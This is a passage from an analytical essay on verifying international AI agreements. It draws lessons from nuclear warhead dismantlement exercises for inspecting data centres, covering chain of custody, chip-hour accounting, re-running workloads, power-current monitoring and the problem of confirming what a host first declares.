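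*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this principle to a complete gateway for a cluster's traffic. The gateway has to replace some numbers in the data packets with random ones, since a host could use them to smuggle out messages. Neither side would trust the other to choose the random numbers, so they use a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and add them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The paper estimates that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a fairly small sum for parts.

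Re-running a sample of the host's workloads on machines of different origin follows the same logic. A host that wanted to pass off a false record would have to make the inspectors' machine produce the same false results as its own. But the machines may be less independent than they look, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Rounding differences could also lead to different results even if neither machine had been tampered with. Cankaya mentions Verde, a system that gets identical results from several models of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Getting identical results from rival manufacturers' chips would be harder.

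Cankaya proposes splitting the work to get around the shortage of trustworthy fast chips. A small, simple device that one side trusts sends a question to an ordinary accelerator that nobody trusts, but withholds the host's recorded answer. The accelerator can't copy an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation. Inspectors can also use the same type of accelerator as the host, which avoids the rounding problem. However, the host supplies the question and could hide a signal in it that makes a rigged accelerator produce the false answer the host had recorded. Using accelerators from more than one supplier would make this harder.

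Cankaya's system also has two political weaknesses. Either side could stall an inspection by making its own machine fail, because the system releases a result only when the machines agree. The agreed limit on failures would discourage this, and the third party's machine could show which side's machine disagreed. The design also assumes that each side can make its own trustworthy chips. A country without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally's machine, which could weaken international acceptance of the results.

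Harack and colleagues are more willing to trust chips. Some accelerators already offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and uses a secret key inside the chip to confirm what software is running. States could use it soon, without waiting for new hardware. However, the host owns the building and has plenty of time to attack the chips. Nvidia's Hopper version is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the confirmation. Cankaya also doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist hostile governments, or even its own government.

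The two positions are closer than they seem. Harack and colleagues accept that a capable state might break confidential computing, and suggest running it alongside network devices. Cankaya accepts that very simple chips can be trusted. A processor like the 6502 could never re-run an AI model, but it could compare two hashes and turn on a light if they match. A false result would do the most damage at that step.

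### A data centre that both sides verify

Sample checks also need a secure place to run. Cankaya's sealed cluster would be in the host's building, but Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre, probably in a third country. The two sides would build, maintain and guard it together, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the building.

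The neutral site gives the host less opportunity to tamper with the machines, but the host has to send its secrets abroad, possibly including its model weights. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but note that nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a site against the most capable states. Letting two rivals inspect everything would make the site even harder to secure. They regard the feasibility of neutral data centres as a crucial question for AI verification. Joint control of the building would not show whether the accelerators inside can be trusted, so the parties would still need to compare results from different machines.

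### The cheapest remedy to test

A neutral data centre would cost far too much for a first exercise, and the American and British portal monitor suggests that joint design takes years. It would be much cheaper for each team to bring one small computer and re-run the same 300 records from a model whose weights are public, then compare the results. The organisers would secretly rig one computer to approve a false record. The exercise would show whether comparing results exposed the rigged machine, and how often unrigged machines gave different results. Because the model is public, both teams could take the computers apart afterwards, which a real host would rarely allow.

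Repeating the 2010 seal trial with optical splitters would cost even less. The host could supply 20 splitters, including one that the organisers had altered, and the inspectors could send ten to a laboratory and install five. This would test the procedure and the laboratory's ability to examine glass, but not the detection of altered chips. An observer should go with the splitters from the box to the rack, because both teams lost sight of the seals on that part of the route.

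## Chain of custody: showing that nothing was removed, swapped or hidden

The chain of custody for the warhead itself has to prevent gaps like the one in the 2010 seal trial, even during days of dismantlement that the inspectors can't watch. They need to know that the same core that went into the room came out, and that no part of it stayed behind or left by another route.

### Sweeping, sealing and glitter

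In the June 2009 exercise, the inspectors first checked that the dismantlement room held no radioactive material. Torland's staff swept it with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors. Using both types made it harder to hide a source, because lead stops gamma rays much better than neutrons. Everyone and everything that then entered or left had to pass a radiation check, except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts. After the dismantlement, the teams swept the room again.

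They also put seals on the containers and, straight after the first sweep, inside the room to show whether anyone had taken material out. The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to detect a swap. Shortly before using each seal, they added ordinary glitter mixed into adhesive, and the mixture set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern once the seal was on the wall or container and again later, then switched rapidly between the two pictures on a screen. In this "blink comparison", a speck that has moved seems to jump. Norway and the United Kingdom found the method very effective, although people disagreed about relying on human judgement.

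At each stage of the dismantlement, the information barrier confirmed which container held the cobalt source. Ordinary detectors then checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive before they left the building. These checks needed no barrier, because an empty container gives off no radiation that could reveal secrets.

Sweeping and sealing were both very slow. Some seals began to peel off the painted walls, others were in places where the glitter was hard to photograph, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles to their satisfaction. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the seals might be adequate for a short period, but a host with the resources of a state could eventually find a weakness in them.

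The inspectors felt afterwards that they had rushed in, and wished they had first studied the room to work out how someone might cheat, which floor plans alone would not have shown them. The partners also noticed several moments when Torland could have diverted material, but doubted that a host would take the risk, because these moments were unpredictable and unlikely to recur. That is less reassuring for a plant that dismantles hundreds of warheads by the same routine, where the host would have time to learn when the inspectors' attention slips.

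### The five measurements

For research purposes, NNSA defines dismantlement as separating a warhead's fissile material from its high explosives. In the simplest case, one container goes in with both and two containers come out. Five measurements could confirm the separation:

1. The first container holds fissile material.
2. The first container holds no explosives.
3. The second container holds explosives.
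4. The second container holds no fissile material.
5. All the fissile material is in the first container.

Presence is the easiest thing to confirm, because a signal above an agreed threshold is enough. Absence is harder to confirm because shielding can hide a signal. But even if the first four measurements are correct, some of the material could be missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core weighs 4 kilograms and the threshold is 2 kilograms. A host could hide 1 kilogram under the floor and put the other 3 in the container, and the container would still pass.

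The fifth measurement would reveal this, and NNSA describes two ways to make it. The direct way is to show that the container coming out holds all the fissile material that went in, but the technology isn't fully developed. The indirect way is to look for fissile material everywhere else: in the room, the explosives container and whatever leaves the building. This uses existing detectors, so people suggest it more often, but someone has to define "everywhere" and then measure all of it, including any wall cavity the inspectors don't know about.

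### A room inside the room

The American and British teams ran into this difficulty while preparing their 2011 exercise at Burghfield. The hosts would not let inspectors or cameras see the disassembly. They also withheld detailed plans of the building, so the inspectors couldn't list every way out of the building. A joint working group decided to build a smaller boundary that both sides could understand completely, and called it the Room-within-a-Room.

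Temporary panels surrounded the work area, with a gap between them and the real walls. Cameras at floor level covered the gap, so anyone who tried to reach a wall would appear on video. The panels could not reach the ceiling because of fire rules, so other cameras covered the space above them, at an angle that kept the disassembly out of view. Each camera sat in a case that would show tampering, in view of at least one other camera. Radiation portals and more cameras covered the corridor, the only normal way in.

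Each night the inspectors sealed the door with a polystyrene bar and aluminium foil. Staff could break through the seal at once in an emergency, but could not easily repair the foil without leaving a visible join.

The inspectors swept the area, put up the panels, tested the system, watched the warhead go in and then left. For several days they returned only each morning and evening to check the door and collect data. When the work was finished, they examined the whole boundary, sealed the containers and swept the area again.

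Both sides agreed that the idea worked, though the equipment needed improvement. The inspectors had to check only one enclosure instead of a whole building, but they still couldn't check all of it properly. The floor was the weakest surface. No camera covered it, and nobody had a temporary floor that could bear the equipment and let inspectors tell tampering from ordinary wear. Photographs of the large panels were not sharp enough to show small changes. The inspectors also couldn't look inside empty containers or under the covers on toolboxes, where a hand-held detector might have missed a well-shielded source.

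The hosts also had to review the video for secrets before releasing it, which took longer than either team had expected. The delays left the inspectors less time to investigate anything odd and lowered their confidence in the data. The system relied so heavily on cameras that seals and tamper-evident cases could only partly make up for losing them.

### How NuDiVe's inspectors lost the chain

The French and German organisers of NuDiVe chose dismantlement for their exercises partly because of this gap in observation. A member of the French team told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that dismantlement is when the chain of custody has to break temporarily without damaging the inspectors' confidence. In the first exercise, in 2019, inspectors checked for diversion immediately before and after a simulated dismantlement. Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Moving From Paper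 To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* that countries with and without nuclear weapons can verify disarmament together. However, they had organised the exercise themselves, and the independent evaluators criticised, among other things, the time it took to apply and check adhesive seals.

For 2022 the organisers added four technologies, according to NuDiVe's documentation:

- A gamma-ray camera replaced the hand-held gamma sweep of the dismantlement room. It could cover places that were awkward to reach and left less room for human error.
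- TRIS, an American template system, compared the warhead with an earlier recording of its radiation. After the dismantlement, it made a new recording of the core in its container.
- An electronic seal with a loop of optical fibre recorded the time and length of every opening.
- Software hashed photographs and video in the secure area. The teams passed the hashes to the inspectors' office by word of mouth, so the inspectors could tell whether the files they received later were the same.

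The rest of the system consisted of a portal monitor, five cameras and hand-held neutron detectors. The portal could detect 50 grams of plutonium if it had little shielding, so a host might still have smuggled out smaller or better-shielded amounts.

The breach happened on 7 April, after the dismantlement. The procedure required the teams to seal the core's container at once, in the room where they had taken the warhead apart. They sealed and removed the other containers first. The hosts then suggested moving the core, still unsealed, to the equipment room, because they wrongly believed the only laptop for the electronic seal was there. The one inspector present agreed without asking the team leader. Nobody had swept the equipment room for radiation or sealed its possible exits.

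The inspectors later reconstructed what happened from video, and their account is in the German Federal Foreign Office and French Foreign Ministry's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. The container stood at the back of the room, in view of only one camera, while the inspector talked with the hosts in the corridor. A host came in, searched through a box and left. Later, while the inspector was busy with the seal, the same host leaned over the unsealed container. By then up to six hosts were in the room with one inspector. A second inspector arrived and cleared the room, but soon afterwards the camera froze and stayed blank for more than 20 minutes.

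The inspectors might still have checked the cart under the container, which could have carried hidden material. But the cart had only gone through the portal with the core on top of it, and both had left the building before anyone noticed the camera failure. The new TRIS recording couldn't rule out diversion either, because the teams made it after the breach and had no earlier recording of the core on its own for comparison. The next day, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm that no material had been diverted. The hosts accepted part of the blame but insisted that nobody could have taken any material.

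The evaluators thought the cameras could have restored the inspectors' confidence if they had worked. They wanted more cameras, at least two inspectors on every task, and a plan for where seals were needed, since the teams had again used too many. They also worried that when the first terminal for the electronic seal failed, the hosts replaced it with one the inspectors had not checked. If the first terminal had planted false code in the seal, the second might have confirmed it. The inspectors had also failed to keep TRIS under constant watch. According to the evaluation published by the German Federal Foreign Office and French Foreign Ministry, this was far more serious than losing track of one core, because a compromised TRIS could allow all future disarmament to be faked.

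In its account of the two exercises, published later in 2022, NTI presents them as a success and does not mention the inspectors' verdict. The evaluators saw value in the failure, and it is the more useful evidence. Better detectors had made the sweep faster and easier, but the chain of custody broke because of a misunderstanding about a laptop. The organisers point out that inspectors can repeat most steps if something goes wrong, but hardly when the error is in moving or sealing the core.

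### Accounting for chip-hours

The counterpart in a data centre is compute accounting, which compares the work the accelerators could have done with the work the host declares. The unit is the chip-hour, one accelerator running for one hour. A host can't save up or copy chip-hours, so a hidden job has to use some of the accelerators' total.

Inspectors would start by counting the accelerators, checking each one against the declared list, tagging it, and sealing the server or rack around it. Without seals, a host could replace declared chips with faster ones or remove some to use elsewhere. Glitter seals would probably work on a rack, but someone should test the adhesive on its painted metal, in the warm air from the servers, before an inspection depends on it. Technicians also need to open racks for repairs. If one accelerator in 1,000 fails each day, somebody will break a seal every day,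 so the agreement needs a routine for replacing seals and storing failed chips until the inspectors have counted them. Inspectors would also need to check the carts that carry spare parts, as NuDiVe's inspectors discovered.

In a data centre, inspectors would search for undeclared accelerators instead of sweeping for radiation. Accelerators give off no radiation that passes through a wall, but a hidden one needs electricity, cooling and a network connection to be useful, whereas plutonium can sit in a cavity for years without losing its value to the host. Inspectors can therefore follow cables and pipes as well as open cabinets.

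At the boundary, network recorders would do the job of the portal monitor by hashing all traffic that enters or leaves, as in the gateway design described earlier. Gaps in recording matter even more here than they did in the equipment room at NuDiVe, because a single 100-gigabit link can carry 15 terabytes in 20 minutes, enough for 15 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A recorder failure should set off an alarm at once and preferably cut the link.

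The final step is to reconcile the records. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sealed section contains 1,000 accelerator chips, which supply 24,000 chip-hours in 24 hours. The host declares how it used those hours, and both sides have agreed how much power each chip draws, including its share of the server's power.

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Power per accelerator | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
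| Training | 14,400 | 1 kW | 14,400 kWh |
| Inference | 7,200 | 1 kW | 7,200 kWh |
| Switched on but idle | 1,920 | 0.2 kW | 384 kWh |
| Off for repair | 480 | 0 kW | 0 kWh |
| Total | 24,000 | | 21,984 kWh |

A dishonest host can always make the chip-hours add up by declaring as idle any hour it wants to hide. The electricity meter provides an independent check. If the host secretly used all 1,920 of the declared idle chip-hours for training, each would take an extra 0.8 kWh. The meter would then show about 1,536 kWh more than the declared use would explain, or 7% of the total.

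A smaller job could disappear into the meter's error. If the reading may be wrong by up to 2%, inspectors can't object to a difference of less than about 440 kWh. The largest workload that could go unnoticed in the idle time is then

0.02 × 21,984 kWh ÷ 0.8 kWh per chip-hour ≈ 550 chip-hours

which equals 23 accelerators working all day.

The meter also can't detect when a host exaggerates how long a permitted job took, since the chips were busy. Re-running a sample of the declared work would give a rough estimate of how long it should take. If that estimate is uncertain by 5%, the host could hide another 5% of the 21,600 working hours, or 1,080 chip-hours. Using both methods, the host could hide about 1,630 chip-hours a day, nearly 7% of what the section can supply.

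If the meter's 2% error is one standard deviation rather than a maximum, an honest host's reading would be more than 2% too high, and so raise a false alarm, on about one day in six. Doubling the alarm limit to 4% would reduce this to about one day in 44, but would also double the amount of computing that could be hidden as idle time, to 1,100 chip-hours.

Errors that always go in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones. Random errors partly cancel out, so over 90 days a daily error of 550 chip-hours would grow only by a factor of √90, to about 5,200. A meter that always reads 2% low would let the host hide 550 chip-hours a day, or 49,500 over the 90 days. Inspectors should therefore compare the meter with one of their own before the trial. A meter that consistently reads high, like the ones inside Meta's racks, would make an honest host appear to be cheating.

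One check can also catch what another misses. A rack of 36 accelerators running all day would use 864 kWh, almost 4% of the declared total. If the inspectors overlooked the rack, its consumption would still show up in the meter reading, provided that it drew its power through that meter. If it drew power from another source, the inspectors would have to find the cable. The 2009 inspectors similarly concluded that sweeps, seals and cameras had to work as layers of one system.

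The 1 kW in the table is a simplification, because different jobs draw different amounts of power. A trial would first need to measure this variation on honest workloads, since it could easily be larger than the meter's error.

### Why the first test should be small

At Meta's site, 28 racks would hold 1,008 accelerators. A host could choose racks whose electrical panels feed nothing else, so that a few power meters cover the whole section. It could also disconnect the racks' back-end network from the rest of the cluster, leaving only the slower front-end links to record. Inspectors could follow every remaining cable by hand. On a whole campus, they would have to do this across five buildings while technicians carried equipment in and out and thousands of links stayed in use.

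A given percentage error also matters more in a larger section. If each chip runs at 40% of its maximum of 10^15 operations per second, as in the earlier example, 1,630 hidden chip-hours a day would add up to about 2 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, less than a thousandth of the large training run in that example. With the same percentage errors, an operator could hide about 1.7 × 10^25 operations at a site with 80,000 accelerators. A method that is accurate enough for the small section could therefore be inadequate for the larger site, even if every meter performed equally well.

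The enclosure would be harder to build than a ring of panels, because a data hall may have cables and cooling pipes under the floor or above the racks, and the Burghfield team never found a satisfactory way to monitor a floor. Panels could also obstruct the airflow. A trial could sensibly use a section with a solid floor and visible pipework, or put the racks in a separate room. Cutting the back-end network removes one of the hardest parts of a real inspection, so a later trial would have to leave the network connected.

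A chain of custody covers only the items that enter it, so the host could do whatever it liked in the next room. Widening the boundary to the whole campus would not solve this, because the host could use another site. Inspectors could follow ten declared warheads perfectly without learning about an eleventh in a bunker elsewhere. Similarly, records can account for every chip-hour on 1,000 declared accelerators while another 1,000 run in an undeclared building.

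A site inspection can still produce clues for people searching elsewhere. Governments could compare the chips' serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records. If a company bought 10,000 accelerators and inspectors can find only 9,000, the company has to explain the missing 1,000. The traffic records might also show a file the size of a finished model arriving from outside, with no declared training run to account for it. But a host that bought its chips secretly and kept the second site's traffic away from the first would leave neither clue.

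## The initialisation problem: is the declared object what the host says it is?

Inspectors can follow a container perfectly and still not know what was in it at the start. In June 2009, inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania were confident that they had followed the declared object, and the information barrier showed a green light all four times they used it. But Norway and the United Kingdom, which ran the exercise, admit that none of their methods could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. In the exercise's scenario, a green light meant only that the container held weapons-grade plutonium, which a host could put there without taking apart a bomb.

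This gap is the initialisation problem. In its report on a December 2011 workshop for twelve states without nuclear weapons, the UK-Norway Initiative asked how inspectors can ensure that a declared warhead in a box "is really a warhead in a box". A host that wanted to keep its ten Odins could build ten imitations, put some spare plutonium in each and let the inspectors follow them to the monitored store. The host would still have the real weapons even if every seal and camera worked properly.

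The British and Norwegian planners did not intend the exercises to solve this problem. They expected better technology to eventually make the chain of custody reliable, and expected that states without nuclear weapons could help achieve this. But they could not say what those states could contribute to initialisation, because the most convincing evidence is the weapon's design, which is secret.

### Papers, casings and deployed weapons

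As further evidence, Torland gave the inspectors redacted papers with a short history of the bomb, including its serial number, dates and signatures. Other papers listed dimensions and serial numbers that the inspectors could check on the object. Before the dismantlement, a few inspectors also saw the outer casing.

A matching serial number shows that the object and the papers agree, but Torland supplied both and could have stamped the number on an imitation. Torland also chose what to redact, so it could have hidden details that would expose a false history. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that such papers have limited value unless measurements and other evidence support them. Papers would be more convincing if someone else had held copies for years, since the host could not rewrite those before the inspection.

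Inspectors who see the casing can rule out a crude imitation, especially if they have an old photograph from another source. The two teams negotiated over the use of published images. But a genuine casing can be empty or hold something else. The LETTERPRESS teams used casings from a real British bomb without needing a real warhead.

Inspectors could also choose a warhead from a deployed missile without giving the host time to prepare. A country relies on its deployed warheads to deter attack, so it is unlikely to replace many of them with imitations. If one missile in ten carried an imitation, inspectors choosing at random would still get a genuine warhead 90% of the time. They could use the chosen warhead as the reference for a template check on others of the same type.

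This is probably the best of the partial remedies, but it requires access to a missile base and an unbroken chain of custody from the missile to the plant. It also works less well for weapons in storage, because the host loses little military strength by replacing one with an imitation. Gravity bombs like the Odin are usually kept in storage.

Participants at the 2011 workshop thought a host's general openness, including about the size of its stockpile, would make its declarations during an inspection more credible. A false history is harder to keep consistent over many years of public statements than in one folder of papers, although those statements still come from the host.

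### Inspectors can test only what the host declares

A vague declaration leaves inspectors with little to check. Norway and the United Kingdom note, for example, that engineers can't set a mass threshold in an information barrier if the host has given no indication of the mass. Suppose Torland declares only that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. A few hundred grams might then be enough for a green light. If Torland declared at least 2 kilograms, the engineers could set the threshold there, and a few hundred grams would fail. But the declaration would also tell Luvania something about the bomb's design.

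The host therefore has to weigh the risk to its secrets against the confidence inspectors would gain. Some hosts will have another reason to be vague, because a vague declaration is harder to break.

AI companies would face the same choice about how much to declare. Inspectors can't check compliance with the proposed 5% limit on computer code in training data unless the company declares what the data was. If the company declares only that a hall "runs AI workloads", almost anything it does there will match the declaration.

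### What a re-run leaves open

Re-running a sample of workloads can show that those workloads used the model whose hash the host committed to. The hash identifies the model file but contains no information about how the host made that file.

Suppose an agreement bans models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a company says its model took half that amount. The inspectors re-run 300 answers, and all match. The company may still have used ten times the declared amount, because nobody can count the training operations by looking at the finished weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the computing used for training, so its inspectors would need other evidence. They might suspect a false declaration if the model performed much better than its declared training would suggest. But better data or methods could also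 explain that, and the company has good reason to keep those secret.

The company could also present the wrong model. If the agreement covers its most capable model, the company could run that model elsewhere and submit a weaker one for inspection. Inspectors could detect a switch between the safety tests and the monitored data centre because the two files would have different hashes, but hashes can't show whether the submitted model was the company's most capable.

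For future models, inspectors can collect evidence during training. The company would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and immediately give the inspectors the hash of each one. Later, the inspectors would choose two neighbouring checkpoints and re-run the training between them on the declared data to see whether the first turns into the second. The two sides could jointly choose the random starting weights, so that the company can't begin with a model it has already trained.

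These checks require a lot of computing. An hour of training on 80,000 accelerators would take 1,000 similar accelerators 80 hours. The checks also can't establish the history of a model that already existed when the agreement began.

For older models, inspectors would have to rely on records and people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs, code and computer usage data. These records would be much stronger evidence than Torland's papers, because a company would struggle to fake months of messages between hundreds of employees. But such access would also give inspectors from a rival country most of the secrets that managed access is meant to protect. Governments might accept that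 in an emergency, but companies would probably resist it as a routine practice.

### Recognising work from electric current

The supply-current experiment mentioned earlier, published in November 2026 as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured how much can depend on the first recording. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model.

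The declared work consisted of reading questions, generating answers and idling. Software learned the normal patterns from recordings of this work, then scored each five-second window of new recordings by how unusual it looked. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for a suspicious score. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

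The software had learned nothing about training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training among declared inference. The software detected all 188 episodes that could be scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. That total includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active.

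The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Although there were no alarms during those 28 minutes, Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm in 8.8 hours would be too many at a larger site, because 1,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 113 false alarms an hour at that rate.

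An alarm means only that the chip is doing undeclared work. When Kimpson ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

Kimpson then changed the reference recordings to see how the monitor would fail. When the recordings contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the inspectors would notice it.

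Other changes caused silent failures. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that taught the software what was normal, but kept it in the ones that set the threshold. The idle time looked so unusual to the software that the threshold rose above the scores that AI training received. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have thought it was working well.

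A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure by training a model while the inspectors record the reference. In Kimpson's test, adding a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings was enough to hide the training that most resembled declared work.

Inspectors can check a monitor by asking the operator to run some training openly. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of this training, while a working one flagged all of it. But the monitor whose threshold recordings contained training would have passed this check, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need test workloads that closely resemble what a cheating operator might run.

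Kimpson compares the reference recording to the template in warhead verification, where the hard part is showing that the first item is authentic. The comparison is good because both methods can be very accurate at matching a false reference. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. They should also record on several days, since a reference from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

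Inspectors could make a reference on their own chips instead of the operator's, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but they would then need to know that the patterns carry over to the operator's chips. Kimpson tried two classifiers, programs that learned to tell training from other work using other researchers' labelled recordings. One misclassified all the reading of questions as training, and the other failed to detect any of the best-hidden training.

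Kimpson did not let the simulated operator adapt its disguises to the monitor, although a determined government would adapt them. The high detection rates are therefore weaker evidence than the silent failures, which happened even without this adaptation.

### What a first declaration should cover

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that states might want to verify, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and how much computing power a company has. A first declaration can't cover all of these well, so it should start with a complete account of how a small group of accelerators was used. The account needs to be complete because a prohibited job could have run during any period left out.

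*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format that would suit this purpose. A company would log every workload with its type, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. The workload types include research and development, inference for outside customers and inference for the company's own staff. The company would then publish totals, such as the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, this share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement to slow down.

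Dean and Larsen don't think the basic log could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, or roughly 5,000 accelerators at Meta's site. That error might be acceptable for a rule about how a company divides its computing, but 5,000 accelerators could do a lot of prohibited training.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) recommends that outside auditors check regular reports on compute allocation as a first step towards slowing AI development. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs these reports, even one that doesn't mention computing, because a company could do the prohibited work on machines that nobody monitors effectively.

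Inspectors would need more than the published totals. Cankaya expects that checking only the total computing used to train a model, or the split between training and inference, will be insufficient. Records of individual workloads would also let inspectors re-run them. For a first trial, the host should commit to a hash of each model and dataset, and declare which accelerators ran each workload and when, including idle time. Kimpson points out that if operators must declare every workload, any undeclared workload is an anomaly, so inspectors don't have to recognise every form of prohibited work.

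### Inference only, or training as well?

The easiest claim to check is probably one of Amodo's examples: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." The model stays the same from one request to the next, so a single hash can identify it for months. Inspectors can also re-run one answer without repeating the work of a whole cluster.

An inference-only agreement also makes the initialisation problem much smaller. The parties could define an approved model by its hash, so inspectors would not need to know how the company trained it. If the parties exchanged lists of hashes on the day a training pause began, no company could add a model it trained later, because it can't calculate the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet. A company would also gain little by leaving an existing model off the list, because it could not use that model on the monitored accelerators, whereas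 a hidden warhead keeps its value in storage.

There is also a political argument for starting here. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would allow them to be switched back on. Governments may find a pause easier to accept if companies can keep serving their customers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests crude measures that governments might introduce quickly: unplugging cables between racks, limiting network speeds, regularly erasing clusters to delete hidden checkpoints, and re-running a sample of outputs. These would also slow training, so inspectors would depend less on detecting every attempt to train. But the article, based on about a week of research, found no prototype that reached the necessary performance, so it is still unclear whether the measures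 would work.

In December 2026, Lui warned against relying mainly on inference-only checks, which would suit a complete pause in training but not an agreement that allowed some training to continue. Lui does not consider these checks useless or propose going straight to training verification, which is arguably harder. Lui notes that the AI 2040 project recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

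That order is reasonable only if work on the second stage starts early. Governments might agree to limit training but refuse to stop it, and researchers who had worked only on inference would then have no suitable method to offer them.

The boundary between inference and training is also less clear than an inference-only claim suggests. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that companies may use additional inference computing to serve outside users or as part of a more complex training programme. For example, an approved model could write a million solutions to programming problems, and the company could use the correct ones to train its successor in another building. Every solution would pass a re-run because the approved model did produce it. Inspectors would need to know who received the output, so Dean and Larsen's distinction between outside customers and the company's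 own staff is useful, although a company could still pose as its own customer.

Inference is the better choice for a first trial because engineers can measure how often honest work fails before handling the much heavier traffic of training. The organisers could answer part of Lui's objection by adding a small training run, perhaps on a single rack, and re-running the work between a few checkpoints.

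### What an exercise could settle

An exercise could measure how much each kind of evidence helps inspectors identify a model. The British and Norwegian exercises never measured how much Torland's papers helped. The organisers of an AI trial could train a set of small models, half within an agreed computing limit and half over it, and keep complete records. The hosts would declare that every model was within the limit. One group of inspectors would receive only the hashes and access to the finished models, a second would also see redacted training logs, and a third would have all of this and could also re-run the training between checkpoints.

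If each group judged 20 models, an inspector who guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. If the logs didn't improve the inspectors' answers, a treaty should not rely on them. The result would apply only to small models and to the kinds of false records the hosts had thought of.

A second exercise could repeat Kimpson's experiment on a full rack, with inspectors present while the hosts record the reference. The organisers would ask some host teams to corrupt the recording and others to cooperate. The exercise would show whether witnessing the recording prevents the silent failures, and how many false alarms a busy rack produces over several weeks.

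## Judging an exercise: confidence, planted cheating and what a success proves

Both teams were highly confident after the June 2009 exercise, despite its obvious weaknesses. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that an international discussion of confidence would ideally need some way to measure it.

The two governments describe no planted cheating, so nobody can compare the inspectors' confidence with their success at catching a dishonest host. Inspectors who had overlooked a theft might have felt just as sure. The inspectors also had reasons to want a good result. As the exercise went on, they realised that other countries would scrutinise their conclusions, and they felt more pressure to deliver what they had agreed. Delegates at the December 2011 workshop noted that both hosts and inspectors want an inspection regime to succeed, because failure would reflect badly on the whole process.

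### Trust and confidence

Researchers at King's College London, who helped design the student exercises in Norway, defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence and trust as positive expectations about another party's motives. Norway and the United Kingdom explain that a state may trust its partner fully and still doubt that it would notice a change in the partner's behaviour, or distrust its partner and still be sure of catching any breach. The two countries want inspections to produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other.

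In their 2009 verdict, the inspectors mixed trust in the host with confidence in the process. They gave Torland's "exemplary" cooperation as one of the grounds for their conclusion, but a host hiding plutonium could have been just as helpful. Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that familiarity can lead one side to mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. They also see a benefit in familiarity, because inspectors who know a plant's routine are more likely to notice a departure from it.

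The student exercises separated these influences more carefully. Players learned about the treaty, the access rules and each side's rights beforehand through lectures and a briefing, so that confusion about the rules would not distort the results. The organisers controlled the technical information players received and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how both changed the inspectors' overall assessment. They collected the players' views through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play.

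In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, which presents some of the project's findings, Reistad and Elbahtimy examine what part trust plays when inspectors lack full information, because they expect secrecy to make complete confidence in dismantlement "impossible or at best very challenging". Norway and the United Kingdom report that confidence rose in their own exercises when inspectors isolated the declared item and kept track of it, when they understood the plant's routine, and when the host was helpful. Ambiguous or inconsistent information lowered confidence.

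These results show what makes inspectors feel confident, which is useful for designing a visit. They don't establish whether the inspectors are right, because a competent cheat would take care to be helpful and consistent.

### How confidence broke between allies

In the 2010–2011 U.S.-U.K. exercise, the United States played Tachonia, which monitored the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to Avalonia, played by Britain. Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016) sets out the exercise's lessons for joint equipment design, access and monitoring procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* highlights their account of a quarrel over authentication.

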